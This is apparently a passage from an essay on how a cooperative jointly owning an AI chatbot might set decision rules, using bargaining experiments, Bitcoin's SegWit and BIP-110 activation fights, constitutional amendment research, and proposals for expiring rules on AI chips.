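Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, measured how much delay unanimity causes. They had 48 Oxford students bargain in groups of three over £20. Everyone in a group proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and the computer then picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal had failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half of the students bargained under majority rule and half under unanimity.

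In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity needs one more vote, but the students were also more likely to refuse an offer under unanimity. When offered about 30% of the money, which in theory is just enough to be worth accepting, 48% refused under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that students refused less often under majority rule because refusing risks being left out of the next proposal, a risk that a player with a veto doesn't face.

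Unanimity delayed agreement among the students more often than majority rule did, but it also led them to propose more equal splits. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave all three players at least 30%. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one player nothing. A failed first round cost a group £2, so the average loss from first-round failures was about 60 pence under unanimity and 26 pence under majority rule. Most people would probably pay the extra 34 pence per group to avoid a large risk of getting nothing.

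Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity again caused more delay, but the difference was no greater in larger groups, contrary to their expectation.

Delays would probably be longer in a cooperative with a model already in use than they were in these experiments. The students all lost money when a proposal failed, so each had a reason to settle. The lab loses nothing by refusing to move the chatbot from 0.4, so it can refuse indefinitely.

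### Bitcoin's 95% threshold

Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator, shows what can happen when a few participants block a change that many others want. Computers called miners add transactions to a shared record in batches called blocks, and other participants' software rejects any block that breaks the rules. If two groups enforce different rules, the record can split, and people may accept payments that others don't recognise.

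To avoid such splits, developers wanted nearly all miners to be ready before a new rule took effect. *Version bits with timeout and delay* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure in which miners mark their blocks to signal that they are ready. A change goes ahead if at least 1,916 (95%) of 2,016 consecutive blocks, about two weeks' worth, carry the mark. If that doesn't happen within about a year, the proposal fails and the old rules stay. Miners who produce just over 5% of the blocks can therefore stop a change by leaving their blocks unmarked.

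The developers used this procedure in 2016 for SegWit, a change that moved signatures to a separate part of each block and made room for more transactions. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Soft fork activation*, support peaked far below 95%. Some users believed that miners were abusing a readiness test to veto a useful change. They released software that, from 1 August 2017, would reject every block without the SegWit mark, so miners who held out risked losing their income.

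A group of miners and businesses then agreed on a way round the threshold. If 80% of blocks over a much shorter period signalled support, the miners would start rejecting unmarked blocks. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (2023) reports that support reached 80% on 20 July and 95% on 8 August, and that SegWit took effect on 24 August. By the time support reached 95%, a miner who left out the mark risked losing the block, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone had come to agree. Opponents who preferred larger blocks started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin Optech notes that people still disagree about which of these events did most to get SegWit activated.

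The 95% threshold delayed SegWit by months but couldn't stop it, because the supporters controlled something the objectors needed. The bank and the school could put similar pressure on the lab by refusing to contribute more data until it approved their update. A formal veto is therefore weaker than it looks when its holder depends on the other stakeholders.

A lower threshold doesn't guarantee change either. In 2026, supporters of BIP-110, a temporary limit on the data that transactions can carry, asked for only 55% of blocks to signal support. Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP-110 Signaling Monitor* showed about 2% shortly before the deadline. The supporters' software started rejecting blocks that didn't signal support on 8 August anyway, as the SegWit campaigners had threatened to do in 2017. b10c's (2026) *BIP-110 monitoring stream* showed that, three days later, the supporters' version of the record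 had gained two blocks and was more than 400 behind. Murch (2026) wrote on the developers' mailing list that the only miner still extending it had given up.

### How much the formal rule matters

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's amendment rule was a weaker predictor of constitutional change than its "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes towards amending the constitution. In their data, countries that required larger majorities even tended to amend more often, whereas they should amend less often if high quorums entrench the status quo.

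They measured a country's amendment culture by how often it had amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* applies this measure to the United States, whose first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. By this measure, American amendment culture is as rigid as possible.

But the Articles of Confederation required every state's consent to an amendment, so the absence of amendments may reflect that requirement and be weak evidence about American attitudes. The states did want change, and they got it by replacing the Articles with a constitution that needed only nine of the 13 states' approval to take effect. The same doubt applies more widely, because most democracies that replaced their constitutions kept their old amendment rules. A country's past rate of amendment therefore partly reflects the rule it still has, so the comparison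 can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of culture.

Ginsburg and Melton's finding is still a reason not to judge a cooperative by its quorum alone. Two cooperatives that both require unanimity could update their models at very different rates, depending on how strictly the owners set their limits and whether they relax them when asked. But software enforces a quorum every time, so the written rule probably matters more in a cooperative than in a country, where courts and politicians can reinterpret it.

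### Letting approval expire

A cooperative can keep its vetoes and change what happens when someone uses one. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to do this for AI chips that enforce rules a group of states must all sign. In their basic design, each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chips then lock down unless their owner installs a newer version. If the states can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

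Without the extension, any state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The danger is greatest if one state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only its rivals' chips.

The extension makes a different kind of cheating possible. If all the states sign stricter rules after discovering a new risk, but an extension needs only a few signatures, some of them could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies. One is to require more signatures, but that makes it easier to block an extension as leverage. With three signatories, for example, two could refuse to extend until the third gave in to their demands. Another is to have chips prove which version they are running, though a state could claim that missing chips were lost in transit.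 The third is for the signing device to number its signatures so that it can't approve two conflicting versions, which needs more research.

Expiry would affect the chatbot cooperative differently depending on how many members must agree to renew the model.

| Members needed to renew | Who can keep the chatbot at 0.4 | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any member | Only all three together |
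| Two | Any two members | Any two members |
| Three | Only all three together | Any member |

If one member's renewal is enough, the lab can renew the model every three months, so expiry changes nothing. If two are needed, the bank and the school can threaten to let the chatbot lapse unless the lab accepts 0.6. The threat works only if the lab believes they would give up the chatbot themselves. If all three must renew, the member that needs the chatbot least has the most power.

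### What the members fall back on

Expiry does less damage if some uses can continue after it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic set of rules that would always permit small computations and perhaps most uses other than developing new AI. They compare the rules to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away, but they expect them to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. They also consider applying expiry only to the chips used for research, so that a failure to agree would halt new development while existing systems kept running. A cooperative could similarly stop training but keep the chatbot available, although any flaws in it would remain.

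The choice of fallback also determines who has the advantage in negotiations. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning about budgets, each member accepts any model at least as close to its ideal as the fallback is.

| If the members don't agree | Models that all three would accept |
|---|---|
| The chatbot stays at 0.4 | Only 0.4 |
| It refuses nothing (0) | 0 to 0.6 |
| It refuses everything (1) | 0.8 to 1 |
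| There is no chatbot, which all three like least | Any |

A restrictive fallback favours the school, even though it sounds neutral and cautious. A chatbot that refuses everything is only 0.1 from the school's ideal, so the school can reject every model below 0.8. The lab and the bank then have to accept a model they dislike or lose nearly all use of the chatbot. The school would therefore have good reason to let talks fail. Members should choose the fallback as carefully as the first model, preferably before they know who will benefit from it.

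### Changes in one direction

Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. It would reassure chip buyers that nobody could impose abusive rules on them later, and it could be as simple as letting buyers decline updates. But then nobody could force buyers to repair a security flaw in the original version. Such a ratchet would make most sense if the first rules were very strict, for example after a serious AI accident. Even then, computations that were initially small enough to permit might eventually become dangerous as algorithms improve.

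A cooperative worried about harmful abilities might want the opposite ratchet, in which a majority can make the model stricter but only unanimity can make it more permissive. Suppose the chatbot is at 0.4 under this rule. The school proposes raising it to 0.8, and the bank agrees because 0.8 is no further than 0.4 from its ideal of 0.6. The lab and the bank would then both prefer to lower it to 0.6, but the school can refuse, which entrenches a model that two of the three members want to change.

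A one-way rule is therefore safer for an ability that nobody should want to restore than for a setting on which reasonable people disagree. The military member might use a rule that lets a majority remove a targeting ability but requires everyone's consent to add one. That would also solve the earlier problem of a single member blocking the removal of a dangerous ability.

Members can also put an expiry date on an update instead of on the model. In March 2013, Bitcoin's developers needed an emergency limit on the size of blocks, because large ones were causing some participants' software to reject the shared record. According to Bitcoin Optech, they programmed the limit to end after several months, when everyone had had time to upgrade. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* likewise proposes emergency halts that expire. The lab might accept a three-month trial of 0.5 if the chatbot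 would then return to 0.4 unless all three members renewed the change. However, users may come to depend on a temporary update, so that by the end of the trial, going back would be more disruptive than keeping it.

### Leaving with a copy

The SegWit dispute ended with some of the losers leaving to run their own currency. Members of a cooperative could similarly leave with a copy of the model if its rules allowed it. Weights are easy to copy, and a member that leaves can change its copy without anyone's approval.

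A member that leaves mainly loses the other members' future data and computing power. Suppose each tenth of a point between the chatbot and a member's ideal costs that member $10,000 a year, and working alone would cost it $30,000 a year. With the chatbot at 0.4, the bank would gain $20,000 by moving a copy to 0.6, so it stays. The school would gain $50,000 by moving a copy to 0.9, so it leaves unless the others offer it at least 0.6. Moving to 0.6 would cost the lab an extra $20,000 a year. Under unanimity, the lab would veto that update if the school couldn't leave, but since the school can, the lab should agree if losing the school would cost it more than $20,000.

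The right to leave is most useful to members that can afford to train a model alone. A small charity with a copy of the weights but no computers to train them on gains little leverage by threatening to leave. Large members could also use the threat to win concessions they couldn't have won by voting.

Letting members leave with a copy of the model also weakens vetoes that protect constraints. If the insurance member blocks an update, the other two can leave with copies and train them to score insurance risk, using what the model learned from the insurance member's data. A contract could place the same limits on every copy, but the members would then have to check models running on computers they don't control. The military member might reasonably refuse to join any cooperative that lets members take the weights with them. These problems matter little when the disagreement is about how chatty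 or cautious a chatbot should be, and leaving with a copy is then an easy way to resolve it.
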